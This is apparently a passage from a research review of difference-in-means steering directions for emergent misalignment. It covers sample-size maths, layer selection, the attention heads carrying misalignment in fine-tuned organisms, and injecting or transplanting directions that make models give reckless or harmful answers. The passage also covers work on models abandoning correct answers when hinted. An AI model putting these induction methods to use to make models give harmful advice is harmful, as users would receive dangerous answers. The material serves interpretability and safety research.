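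The main assumption, a mild one, is that the model's reading predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant guess, as measured by any of the usual classification loss functions. Belrose shows that β · v must then be positive. If it were zero or negative, the model's reading would be no higher on average for the examples labelled as having the trait than for the others. Replacing every reading with the overall average could not then make the predictions worse, so a constant guess would do at least as well, which contradicts the assumption.

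Adding v therefore always raises the reading. For any direction other than v's, some β that satisfies the assumption makes the reading fall, by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, if v = (1, 0), a model with β = (1, −2) satisfies the assumption because β · v = 1, but adding the nearby direction (0.8, 0.6) changes its reading by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Difference-in-means is therefore the best choice in the worst case. A second EleutherAI post gives a similar result for removing a binary concept from activations.

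The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. With β = (0.01, 1), adding one unit of (1, 0) raises the reading by only 0.01, while adding (0, 1) would raise it by 1. If β were known, the best direction would be β. The guarantee also doesn't rule out side effects. In the example with casual style, a part of the model that detects style, with β = (0, 1), also satisfies the assumption, since β · v = 1.8. Adding v is therefore certain to raise the model's reading of casualness along with its reading of the trait.

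The theorem also makes two stronger assumptions. The first is that the later layers of the language model are linear. They are not, so a weighted sum can only approximate what they do, and the approximation may fail for large pushes. The second is that v is computed from exact averages over all possible examples. An average over 50 answers gives a slightly different v, for which the guarantee no longer holds.

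### How many examples are enough

Let S be the squared length of the true difference between the class averages, and let T be the total variance within a class, the sum of the variances along every axis. For simplicity, assume that T is the same for both classes. The sampling error in the average of n independent examples is a random vector whose expected squared length is T/n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) similarly proves that when only one of the two sets is random, the variance of the difference of means is proportional to the total variance and falls as 1/n.

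With two independent sets, the errors add up:

expected squared length of the error = T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of this error is at right angles to the true difference, provided that the variance is spread over many directions. The estimated v then has a component of about √S along the true direction and a squared length of about S + T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

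cos² ≈ S / (S + T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If S = 100 and T = 2,500, the true difference has length 10 and a typical example lies 50 from its class average.

| Examples per class | Typical length of v | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.5 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 11.5 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 10.5 | 0.95 |

The raw length of v is a poor guide. In the second column, with ten examples per class, v is more than twice as long as the true difference, and most of that length is noise. This is consistent with *What Can We Actually Steer?*, where the differences shrink as steering improves, although that paper attributes the shrinkage to regression to the mean.

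The size of the smaller class limits the direction's accuracy. A thousand answers of which 20 are misaligned give a cosine of 0.66, lower than with 50 answers of each kind. This is a practical problem for model organisms that rarely misbehave. The sample sizes in the formula are numbers of independent examples, so 500 tokens from one answer count as one example, and ten answers to one question count as fewer than ten.

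Pairing answers to the same question can reduce the error. Any variation the two answers share cancels in the subtraction, so the squared error becomes the total variance of the paired differences divided by the number of pairs, instead of T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). A correlation of 0.5 within pairs halves the squared error, which would raise the cosine for fifty pairs from 0.71 to 0.82.

Braun measured how many pairs real directions need to become stable, using activations from layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, he computed v from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared it with v from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine between the two exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Behaviours that were easier to steer tended to need fewer pairs.

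These figures are somewhat too favourable because the 500 pairs include the subset. Even with no true difference, the direction from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with the direction from all 500. The correction is small here, since a measured cosine of 0.95 still implies that the subset's direction has a cosine of about 0.93 with the true one. A bigger concern is that Braun's pairs differ in a single answer token, such as A or B. Free-form answers of several hundred words vary in many more ways, so 150 pairs of them may not be enough.

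### Comparing two halves of the data

S and T are unknown, but a researcher can estimate the sampling error by splitting the examples at random into two halves, computing the difference-in-means vector for each half, and taking the cosine, r, between the two vectors. Both vectors contain the same true difference but have independent errors, so their dot product is about S, and r is about S divided by the expected squared length of either vector. That ratio is the squared cosine between one half's vector and the true difference.

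The direction from all the data has half the squared error, so its cosine with the truth is approximately

√(2r / (1 + r))

Researchers in other fields call this the Spearman–Brown correction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses its use on brain recordings, where researchers commonly average 2r/(1 + r) over many random splits before taking the square root. Averaging is sensible here too, because a single split can give a high r by chance. In the example with 50 answers per class, each half has 25 and r is only 0.33, yet the formula correctly returns 0.71 for the full set, so a low r makes the full-set direction look worse than it is.

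Jalal-Kamali reports such a check on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model asked a clarifying question instead of answering for 42 of 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. Jalal-Kamali took the activations at the last prompt token in layer 40 of 80 and subtracted the average for the other 58 requests from the average for these 42. Directions computed separately from two halves of the data, with 50 requests in each, had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. By the formula above, each half's direction has a cosine of about 0.91 with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give, and a direction from all 100 requests would reach 0.95.

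He also fitted a ridge-regularised direction, using a linear model that penalises large weights. The directions fitted on the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.29, yet the method separated the held-out requests about as well as difference-in-means, with AUC scores of 0.96 and 0.91 against 0.89 and 0.96. (An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.) With 50 examples in 8,192 dimensions, many different directions can classify well. Any of them can serve as a detector, but interpreting a direction or comparing it with another model's requires a repeatable estimate.

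This is good evidence for preferring difference-in-means in small samples, but it comes from one behaviour at one layer. Jalal-Kamali also did not fine-tune the model to produce the behaviour or compare it with an earlier version. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model, and its habit of asking for clarification presumably came from its developers' training. The direction for a deliberately trained trait could be easier or harder to estimate.

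In a split-half check on a fine-tuned model, the two halves should not share questions, or r will be too high. Extraction and test sets should not share questions either. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled trait labels gives a baseline r, which should be close to zero.

A high r shows that the direction is repeatable, but a confound is just as repeatable as a trait. In the example with casual style, both halves would converge on (2, 1.8), and r would approach 1 while the cosine with the trait stayed at 0.74. Jalal-Kamali's data may contain such a confound. He trained a classifier on the activations of a much smaller model, which had not written any of the responses, to predict which requests would lead the 70B model to ask for clarification. Its balanced accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.87 using the 70B model's own activations and 0.5 for chance. He attributes this to some requests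 being more ambiguous than others. Part of the agreement between the two halves may therefore come from the ambiguity of the requests rather than the model's tendency to ask about it.

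## Finding the layer where the direction matters

Difference-in-means produces one direction per layer, so a researcher who wants to steer a 48-layer model usually has to choose one of 48. Researchers often write that a trait sits in the middle layers, which can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a researcher read the trait? | Measure how well the direction separates the two classes at each layer | Whether the model uses the difference |
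| Where does adding the direction produce the trait? | Steer at one layer at a time | Whether the fine-tuned model produces the trait in the same way |
| Which components write the direction? | Patching: copy one component's output from the fine-tuned model into the starting model | Whether the component only passes on an earlier change |
| Where did fine-tuning make the change that matters? | Copy weights instead of outputs, or fine-tune one layer at a time | Whether a change elsewhere would have done as well |

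Within one model, the layer that fine-tuning changes can differ from the layers where the direction can be read and the layers where steering works. Suppose fine-tuning changes an MLP in layer 5 so that it marks every request for advice. An attention step in layer 20 collects these marks and writes a direction that represents reckless speakers, which later layers turn into words. A researcher could read the direction from layer 20 to the last layer, but steering with it might stop having an effect well before then.

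### Measuring the separation at each layer

The activations used to compute the directions are enough for a first comparison of the layers. For each layer, the researcher computes d′, the distance between the class averages along that layer's direction divided by the standard deviation within each class. Layers can be compared by d′ because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. If the averages at one layer are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2. If every activation at a later layer is ten times longer, the length of the difference vector rises to 20 and the standard deviation to 10, so d′ is still 2.

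However, d′ comes out too high if the same examples supply both the direction and the score. The direction points from one sample average to the other, so it picks up any chance difference between them. Suppose the classes do not really differ, and activations vary equally along k perpendicular directions. With n examples per class, chance alone gives

d′ ≈ √(2k/n)

For k = 200 and n = 50, this d′ is 2.8, which would look like a strong separation. Since k can vary with depth, chance can also change the ranking of the layers. A better method is to compute the direction from half the examples and d′ from the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. Keeping the sign of the difference between the averages lets chance differences cancel.

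### Steering at one layer at a time

A steering sweep tests whether the direction affects behaviour. At each layer, the researcher adds the direction at several strengths, has the model answer validation questions, and asks a judge to score the answers for the trait and for coherence. The researcher then represents each layer by its best strength that keeps the answers coherent, and uses a separate set of questions for the final score.

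Hundia and colleagues tried five steering strengths at each of 22 layers, which took 110 runs for every combination of model and behaviour. They then checked how many of these runs they could avoid by using d′ to choose the layers. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, and trying the three highest takes 15. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut recovered.

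| Activations that supplied the direction | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the three highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a free-form answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a free-form answer | 33% | 90% |

The three-layer shortlist works well in most cases, so the layers where the classes separate best are often good places to steer. But the shortlist sometimes misses a much better layer, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, with directions from the last prompt token, the layer with the highest d′ scored 0.44 and the best of the three scored 0.60, while the full sweep found a layer that scored 0.97.

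Hundia and colleagues also tested only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found little effect outside that range. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, this leaves out the first ten and the last ten. Their results show that d′ is useful for choosing among the layers they tested, but don't establish that the best layer is always one of them. They did not fine-tune the behaviours into the models either. For a new fine-tune, adding one early and one late layer to the shortlist would be sensible. Testing the resulting five layers at five strengths each takes 25 runs, compared with 240 for a full sweep of a 48-layer model.

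### A scan of 36 layers

Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect of fine-tuning at every layer of their medical, financial and sports organisms, all trained from the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They gave ten validation questions to an organism and to the starting model, and took the activation at the last prompt token, just before the answer begins. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between this activation and the organism's misalignment direction, then subtracted the starting model's value from the organism's. A positive result means that fine-tuning has turned the activation towards the direction.

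| Organism | Layer 20 | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.0560 | 0.0710 | 0.0761 | 0.0564 | 0.0331 |
| Financial | 0.0409 | 0.0724 | 0.0867 | 0.0632 | 0.0409 |
| Sports | 0.0278 | 0.0606 | 0.0731 | 0.0709 | 0.0656 |

In the full scan, the shift was largest at layer 23 for the medical and financial organisms. At that layer, it was positive for all ten questions in all three organisms. Layer 23 is two thirds of the way through the network, at the upper edge of the middle layers.

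The sports organism does not have the same clear peak. Its shift levels off from roughly layer 23 and at layer 27 was still 90% of its layer 23 value, while the medical and financial shifts had fallen to 43% and 47% of theirs. The largest sports shift was 0.0732 at layer 35, the last layer, compared with 0.0731 at layer 23, but a difference of 0.0001 over ten questions is not meaningful.

Haseeb and Tahir used layer 23 for all three organisms. They wanted an intermediate layer where the shift was large and consistent, and they chose it before looking for the components responsible for the shift. They describe this layer as a place where the direction can be traced, not as the place where misalignment arises.

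Haseeb and Tahir also checked that the direction at layer 23 affects behaviour. Adding it raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20 for the medical organism, from 7 to 10 out of 20 for the financial one and from 30 to 48 out of 80 for the sports one. The first two increases are small enough to be chance. The third is more convincing, although answers to the same question are not independent. Haseeb and Tahir report steering only at layer 23, so we can't tell whether it works better there than at other layers. They also report no comparison with a random direction, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model.

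### The attention heads that write the direction

Each attention step consists of several heads, which read from earlier tokens independently and add their outputs to the residual stream. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 16 heads in every layer. To find the ones that write the misalignment direction, Haseeb and Tahir ran the starting model on the 50 extraction questions. At every token of the prompt, they replaced one head's output with that of the same head in the organism, and the rest of the computation used the starting model's weights. They measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards the organism's direction.

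They repeated this for all 368 heads in layers 0 to 22 and kept the five with the largest effect for each organism. Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 were in the top five for all three organisms. If each organism's five had been drawn at random from the 368, the expected number of heads common to all three would be less than 0.001. The overlap is far larger than chance would produce, though the organisms share a starting model, similar data and the same test answers.

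All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22. The method could not have found a head above layer 22, because it measures the result at layer 23. It also covers only attention heads, although the LoRA training also changed the MLPs.

On the validation questions, copying an organism's five heads together into the starting model produced a shift of 0.0164 for the medical organism (about 22% of the full shift at layer 23), 0.0420 for the financial one (about 48%) and 0.0380 for the sports one (about 52%). A random set of heads from the same layers produced 3% to 5% of the full shift.

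In the behavioural test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each organism's five selected heads, as it wrote its answers, with those the starting model computed on the same text. They repeated this for each organism with ten random sets of other heads, matched to the selected set in the number of heads per layer. They collected 16 answers to each of nine questions in each condition.

| Share of answers judged misaligned | Medical | Financial | Sports |
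|---|---|---|---|
| Organism unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In every organism, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets. The reduction exceeded the random average by 10.6 percentage points for the medical organism (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2), 42.8 for the financial one (31.9 to 53.9) and 31.5 for the sports one (19.7 to 44.7). The number of coherent answers rose in all three. On 30 elementary mathematics questions, replacement changed each organism's score by at most one.

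The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to misaligned behaviour. But because the random heads came from the same layers, it doesn't show whether those layers matter more than others. Testing that would mean comparing the selected heads with heads from layers 5 to 10, or 28 to 33. The medical organism still gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time, which means much of its misalignment must pass through other components.

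Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one organism to another. On average, the moved outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving organism's own three heads had on its log-probability margin. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least in how they affect the model's preference between fixed answers.

### Where fine-tuning changed the weights

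A head in layer 21 can behave differently after fine-tuning even if its own weights haven't changed, because its inputs have. Copying the head's output into another model includes the effect of those changed inputs, whereas a head copied by its weights alone runs on the other model's inputs.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on pretrained Llama models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used six formatting instructions, such as writing entirely in capital letters. For each instruction, they took the tuned model's average activation with the instruction and subtracted its average without it. They then added the resulting vector to the pretrained model at different layers and chose the layer where it recovered most of the tuned model's performance. In the 3B model, the chosen layer was middle-to-late for all six instructions.

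They then copied single components from the tuned model into the pretrained one and measured how far the activation at the chosen layer moved towards the direction. For the capital-letters instruction, when they copied outputs, the largest shifts came mainly from attention heads in the middle layers and from nearby neurons, the individual units of an MLP. When they copied weights, the largest shifts came from neurons in much earlier layers. Switching off a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons probably carry the change made by tuning, while the middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on.

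The comparison may favour neurons. Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only two of the four weight matrices that an attention head uses, because several heads can share the other two. Instruction tuning also changes a pretrained model much more than a narrow LoRA fine-tune does. Even so, the results show that a middle-layer peak in patching is weak evidence about where training changed the weights.

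In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied a different behaviour and also found that the heads that carry it are not where training made the difference. The behaviour is abandoning a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance by adding "I think the answer is B." In three of five models, eight attention heads in the middle and late layers accounted for most of these switches. When those heads in a tuned model were given the query and output weights of its pretrained version, the tuned model switched answers about as often as before. Copying the early layers of a tuned model into the pretrained one made the pretrained model switch more often.

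Single-layer training is another way to test which layers can produce a trait on their own. The researcher trains a LoRA correction in one layer, keeps every other layer frozen, checks whether the trait appears, and repeats this at different depths. If training layer 10 alone makes a model misaligned, a change in layer 10 is sufficient. But ordinary training, which can change every layer, may not put the change there. A single trained layer also has to produce the whole trait, so it may learn a solution that ordinary training would not.

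The opposite test is easy to run on a finished LoRA organism. Each layer has its own corrections, so the researcher can set one layer's corrections to zero, leave the others in place and measure the misalignment again. A large drop means that the organism depends on that layer's corrections. A small drop is harder to interpret, because several layers may have learned overlapping corrections, and removing one layer's might then make little difference. Removing the corrections from several neighbouring layers together would help to detect this overlap.

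### Middle-layer results from other kinds of training

Gupta and colleagues also studied the last stage of training in two open models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whose developers had published versions from before and after it. This stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for answers a program can check. It made the models more responsive to hints, so Gupta and colleagues asked which layers caused the change.

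One experiment ran each version of a model with the other version's attention patterns in only six layers at a time, leaving the weights unchanged. Attention patterns determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. Swapping them in layers 10 to 15 of Tulu or 12 to 17 of OLMo moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Both models have 32 layers, so these bands lie between about a third and just over half of the way through.

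Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle band must move the difference more than twice as far as the strongest control, but in Tulu it did not. Some of the random sets of layers used as controls included layer 17, which contains an important head for this behaviour, and these sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference. A second round of controls excluded layer 17, the middle band and the layers with heads that read the hint, and all 20 sets in each model moved less than 30%. This is strong evidence that most layers matter little, but in Tulu the difference can also act through layer 17, just above the chosen band.

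*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Chaudhury compared the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. He replaced the pretrained model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured the change in preference between the answers. The middle layers had the largest effects. A sparse regression predicting these effects from the size of the activation change at each layer gave only layer 8 a non-zero coefficient.

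This kind of regression often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest, so other layers may matter even though only one survived. The coefficient for layer 8 is also negative (−0.18), which would mean that larger changes there went with smaller gains. The patching result has a more basic problem. Replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model's output, because it contains the result of everything that model has computed. If Chaudhury replaced whole activations at every token, as his description suggests, it is hard to see why the late layers had so little effect.

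*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) followed persona directions through two models, using system prompts rather than fine-tuning to produce the personas. It computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer and compared them across layers. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, then turned sharply at the attention step of layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. After that, it stayed much the same to the end. The turn comes roughly 70% of the way through Qwen and 45% of the way through Llama, so a relative depth that suits one model may be a poor choice for another.

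Within those two attention steps, three heads contributed most of the persona direction, and adding the direction at these heads alone raised the trait scores substantially. Haseeb and Tahir's fine-tuned organisms also depend on a few heads somewhat past the midpoint of the network. The same heads may be involved in both cases, but Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether fine-tuning affects the heads that respond to a persona prompt.

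### Evidence for later layers

Not every study finds a middle peak. In Qwen2.5-32B models fine-tuned on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found that movement along the misalignment direction was concentrated in a late band of layers. Models trained on secure code did not show this rise, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself produce it. Movement back towards the model's state before chat training, measured separately, was similar for secure and insecure code at every depth.

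Drake and Eberstadt's interventions also worked late in the network. Adding the direction at a late layer produced some misalignment in another model. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction in the band where the effect peaked cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% and left coherence about the same. Removing it at every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. The band matters for this model, although they report no rate for removing the direction in the middle layers alone. The further drop suggests that layers outside the band also contribute, unless the drop comes mostly from the loss of coherence.

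Part of the disagreement with Haseeb and Tahir may come from how the two studies measure movement. Drake and Eberstadt use the projection in raw units, while Haseeb and Tahir use the change in cosine. These measures can rank layers differently because activations usually grow longer with depth, as every layer adds its output to the running sum. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component of length 1 along the direction at a middle layer, where the rest of the activation has length 10, and a component of length 1.5 at a late layer, where the rest has length 30. The late layer looks more important by projection (1.5 against 1), but the middle layer looks more important by cosine (about 0.10 against 0.05).

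Both measures are valid, but each tends to favour a different part of the network. If Drake and Eberstadt's layer-by-layer profile uses raw units, growing activations could explain some of the concentration in late layers. Growing activations could also explain some of the fall after layer 23 in Haseeb and Tahir's medical and financial organisms. Reporting both measures and d′ would help to separate these effects. The studies also differ in model size, training data and the answers used to compute the directions, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain all the differences in their results.

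*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers. But the layers that change most may not be the ones that produce a particular trait, since a top layer could change a lot because the model has learned a new format or vocabulary.

### Why steering might work best in the middle

The usual explanation is that a direction needs layers both before and after it. The model needs the early layers to process the text into a representation as abstract as a reckless speaker, and the later layers to turn that representation into words. A vector added too early does not match any representation the next layers use, and one added too late has little computation left to influence.

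Izawa and colleagues' results fit the first half of this explanation. Before the sharp turn, the persona direction differs from the one in the rest of the network, so adding the early version may not affect later layers in the same way. Sun and colleagues provide evidence for the second half. When they switched off neurons above their chosen layer, performance quickly collapsed, and restoring those neurons recovered much of the behaviour. Evidently, much of the processing that turns the direction into text happens in the layers above.

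The structure of the network also limits what late steering can do. If an experimenter adds a vector to a token halfway through a 48-layer model, attention can carry the change to later tokens in each of the remaining 24 layers. A vector added after the last layer can change only the probabilities for the next word, because no attention steps remain. It cannot change how the model interprets the earlier text, though it may still make the model choose a reckless word, which then affects the rest of the answer.

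On this account, the best place to steer is just before the components that use the direction. An experiment by Gupta and colleagues is consistent with this. At layer 12 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the difference in activations between a fine-tuned version and the pretrained model, then added it to the pretrained model. The steered model followed the hint on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model, and a random direction produced no increase. In Tulu, which was trained from the same pretrained model, the first heads that read the hint are at layer 16, four layers after the steered layer. Gupta and colleagues chose layer 12 for this test and did not present it as the best layer.

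A second explanation is that fine-tuning mainly changes the weights of the middle layers. Both weight-copying studies found important changes earlier in the network, which is evidence against this. But neither study used a narrow harmful dataset, so the explanation could still be true of emergent misalignment. Training single layers and resetting the corrections one layer at a time would test it directly.

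### How a middle peak can appear by accident

A steering sweep can peak in the middle layers even if the direction works equally well at every layer. This happens when the experimenter adds a vector of the same length at each layer, while the activations grow longer with depth.

| Layer | Typical activation length | Size of the push relative to the activation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 100% | Incoherent text |
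| Middle | 80 | 25% | Coherent text with the trait |
| Late | 400 | 5% | Little change |

The coherence floor excludes the early answers and the judge detects no trait in the late ones, so only the middle layer appears to work. In this example, a push of 25% would have worked at all three layers. To avoid the misleading result, the experimenter can choose the strength separately at each layer or set it as a fraction of the typical activation length there. Hundia and colleagues took the first approach in their free-form tests. At each layer, they discarded any strength that left fewer than 29 of 32 answers fluent, then kept the best-scoring one that remained. They tried only five strengths, so a layer could still score badly because its best strength fell between two of them.

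Using the raw difference vector instead of one with a fixed length sometimes helps, because the difference between the classes often grows along with the activations. But it also gives a larger push to components with larger differences, which can bias comparisons between components. Izawa and colleagues multiplied the raw difference at each attention or MLP output by 2.5 and found large effects only at the attention steps where the persona direction turns. This test shows which components already contribute most to the persona, but a push of equal length at another component might also have worked.

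A middle peak can also result from which layers researchers test. The main method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses only the middle layer, on the expectation that representations are richest there. According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues searched for persona vectors at every fourth layer. Izawa and colleagues used the layers selected in that search for their own first experiments, with layer 20 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for all traits in Llama-3.1-8B. Nadaf intervened at three layers between 38% and 63% of the model's depth, and Braun measured d′ at a single layer.

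Testing the middle layers more thoroughly than the others is a reasonable way to save computing time, and a direction that works at the chosen layer is still a real result. But studies that do this cannot count as separate confirmations that the middle is best. Testing a few early and late layers, each with its own range of strengths and a random direction of the same length for comparison, would be enough to show whether the effect really peaks in the middle or researchers just choose those layers out of habit.

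## Adding the direction to produce the behaviour

A direction that separates bad answers from good ones may play no part in producing them. To find out, a researcher can steer a model without the trait and check whether the trait appears. At a chosen layer and token, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + αu

where u is the direction and α is the strength, or dose. Some researchers add the raw difference-in-means vector v instead. Either way, the model continues from h′ as usual and its weights stay the same. Besides the layer, the researcher has to choose the dose, the tokens and whether to push at one layer or several.

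### Choosing the dose

The size of the added vector is best stated as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, because activations grow longer with depth. Adding too large a vector damages the text because of a step that the layer equations given earlier leave out. Before each attention or MLP step, the model rescales the activation to a roughly standard length. If h has length 100 and the added vector has length 50 at right angles to it, the sum has length 112, and after rescaling the original content is 89% of the size it would have been without the addition. If the added vector has length 500, the sum has length 510 and that figure falls to 20%. The next layers then receive mostly the added vector, whatever the user asked.

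Misalignment therefore tends to rise and then fall as the strength of the added direction increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* adds the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its starting model to the starting model's activations. On a set of 313 harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers 0.32% of the time at a strength of 1, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and never at 5. Only four answers at a strength of 5 were coherent enough to count, so the zero doesn't show that the model was safe. Testing only strengths of 1, 3 and 5 would have missed the peak and given a highest rate about a third as large.

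Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained vectors to produce nine behaviours in 18 models and measured how precisely the vectors' strength had to be set. A vector typically kept at least 90% of its effect when rescaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, and at least half when rescaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times. If the ranges have the same relative widths for difference-in-means vectors, a sweep that doubles the strength at each step will test at least one strength in the wider range but may miss the narrower one.

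Gröger and colleagues also rotated the vectors. Rotations of up to 34° kept 90% of the effect, and rotations of up to 50° kept half. The noisy direction in the earlier example, estimated from 50 examples per class, had a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. That is an angle of 45°, so it might still steer moderately well. The tolerance depends on the direction of the error, though. Both limits were lower, at 13° and 26°, when they rotated one trait's vector towards another's.

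### Choosing the tokens and the number of layers

Steering need not cover the whole answer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steers only at the tokens of the prompt and the first three steps of the answer, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. Gröger and colleagues found evidence that the prompt matters most, at least for short answers. When they applied LoRA corrections only while the model processed the question, it kept 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning, compared with 12% when they applied them only while it generated the answer. However, their six tasks had fixed correct answers, and a model that writes several paragraphs of advice has more opportunity to go wrong.

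Vectors added at several layers accumulate, because the residual stream is a running sum. If an experimenter adds similar vectors at four neighbouring layers, the activation after the fourth contains all four, unless the layers in between have cancelled some of them. A strength of 1 at four layers is therefore closer to a strength of 4 at one layer than to a strength of 1 at one layer.

Adding a direction at a single layer is sometimes not enough to change the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ratings of how happy, sad or frightening a story was, first using the weights of linear probes trained to predict the ratings from activations. Adding a probe's weights at one layer barely changed the ratings. Probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When they added probe weights at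 seven layers in a row, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected for the added vector. The vector may instead have remained in the residual stream, but in a direction that the later probes, each with its own weights, did not detect. Only the probe vectors had this problem. Difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer and disturbed the other emotions less, although their largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller. This fits Belrose's result that difference-in-means is the safer choice when the researcher doesn't know how the model reads a trait.

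### Nadaf's injection into the released model

The clearest demonstration that a direction can produce emergent misalignment uses a model that had not been fine-tuned for it. Nadaf took the subspace that separates reckless from careful speakers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added it back to the same model at layers 18, 24 and 30. As the dose increased over the planned range, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A fine-tuned model organism gave misaligned answers to the same questions 27.7% of the time.

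At the next higher steering strength, the measured rate of misaligned answers fell below 45.4% because many answers were incoherent and so did not count as misaligned. The model had not become safer, since 87% of its coherent answers were misaligned. These figures imply that at most about half of its answers were coherent (0.454/0.87 = 0.52).

A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these doses, so disturbing the model is not enough to cause it. But Nadaf drew only one random subspace, and a random direction in 5,120 dimensions lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, so it may have little effect on later layers. A direction that represents something else, such as sentiment, would be a stricter control. The speaker subspace also overlaps with a direction for the model's role as an assistant (average cosine 0.565), so the injection may work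 partly by pushing the model out of that role.

The result shows that the released model can already give reckless advice on many subjects, and that adding this subspace can trigger such advice. It does not show that fine-tuning triggers it in the same way. Nadaf found the subspace by telling the model that a speaker was reckless, so adding it should have roughly the same effect as a system prompt that says this. A system prompt that asks for harmful advice can also make a model give it, but that does not show that fine-tuning works by inserting a hidden prompt.

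At the highest planned dose, the injected model was more misaligned than the organism on seven of the eight standard questions, by 36 percentage points on average. A fairer comparison would use a dose at which both models have the same overall rate of misalignment, then check whether they are misaligned on the same questions and in similar ways.

### Moving a direction into another model

Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it at a late layer to a second model that shared only the first one's pretraining. They needed the second model because adding the direction to a model without chat training mostly made its text incoherent. The second model had not gone through the fine-tuning that produced the direction, so that fine-tuning cannot explain any misalignment that appears.

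In three training runs with different random seeds, the transplant produced an average of 2.83% misaligned answers (about 23 of 800 per run), compared with about 1.1% (about nine of 800) for random directions of the same length. In a larger test of another run, 3.55% of 2,000 answers were misaligned, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% with no steering. With a sentiment direction of the same length, 0.38% of 800 answers were misaligned. The misaligned answers occurred on all eight test questions.

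This is decent evidence that the direction represents something specific to misalignment, and that it represents something similar in both models. The 3.55% rate is low, but fine-tuning on insecure code itself produced only 1.84% misaligned answers in the model without chat training and 3.41% in the chat model, so the transplant is about as strong as the fine-tuning it came from. However, it reduced coherence more than Nadaf's injection did. The rate rises to 4.92% among coherent answers, so only about 72% of the answers were coherent. Drake and Eberstadt also left out a fourth run because its model gave too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction, so the average covers only fine-tunes that had worked.

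Bad medical advice is a stronger test because full fine-tuning on it produces about 22% misaligned answers, so there is a larger effect to reproduce. When Drake and Eberstadt added the medical direction to the model without chat training, the effect was modest and clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest dose. The direction may be a minor part of what medical fine-tuning does, or this model may have been unable to express it coherently. Pushing a smaller model along a misalignment direction while it trained on code did not install the trait.

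### Adding the difference between two models

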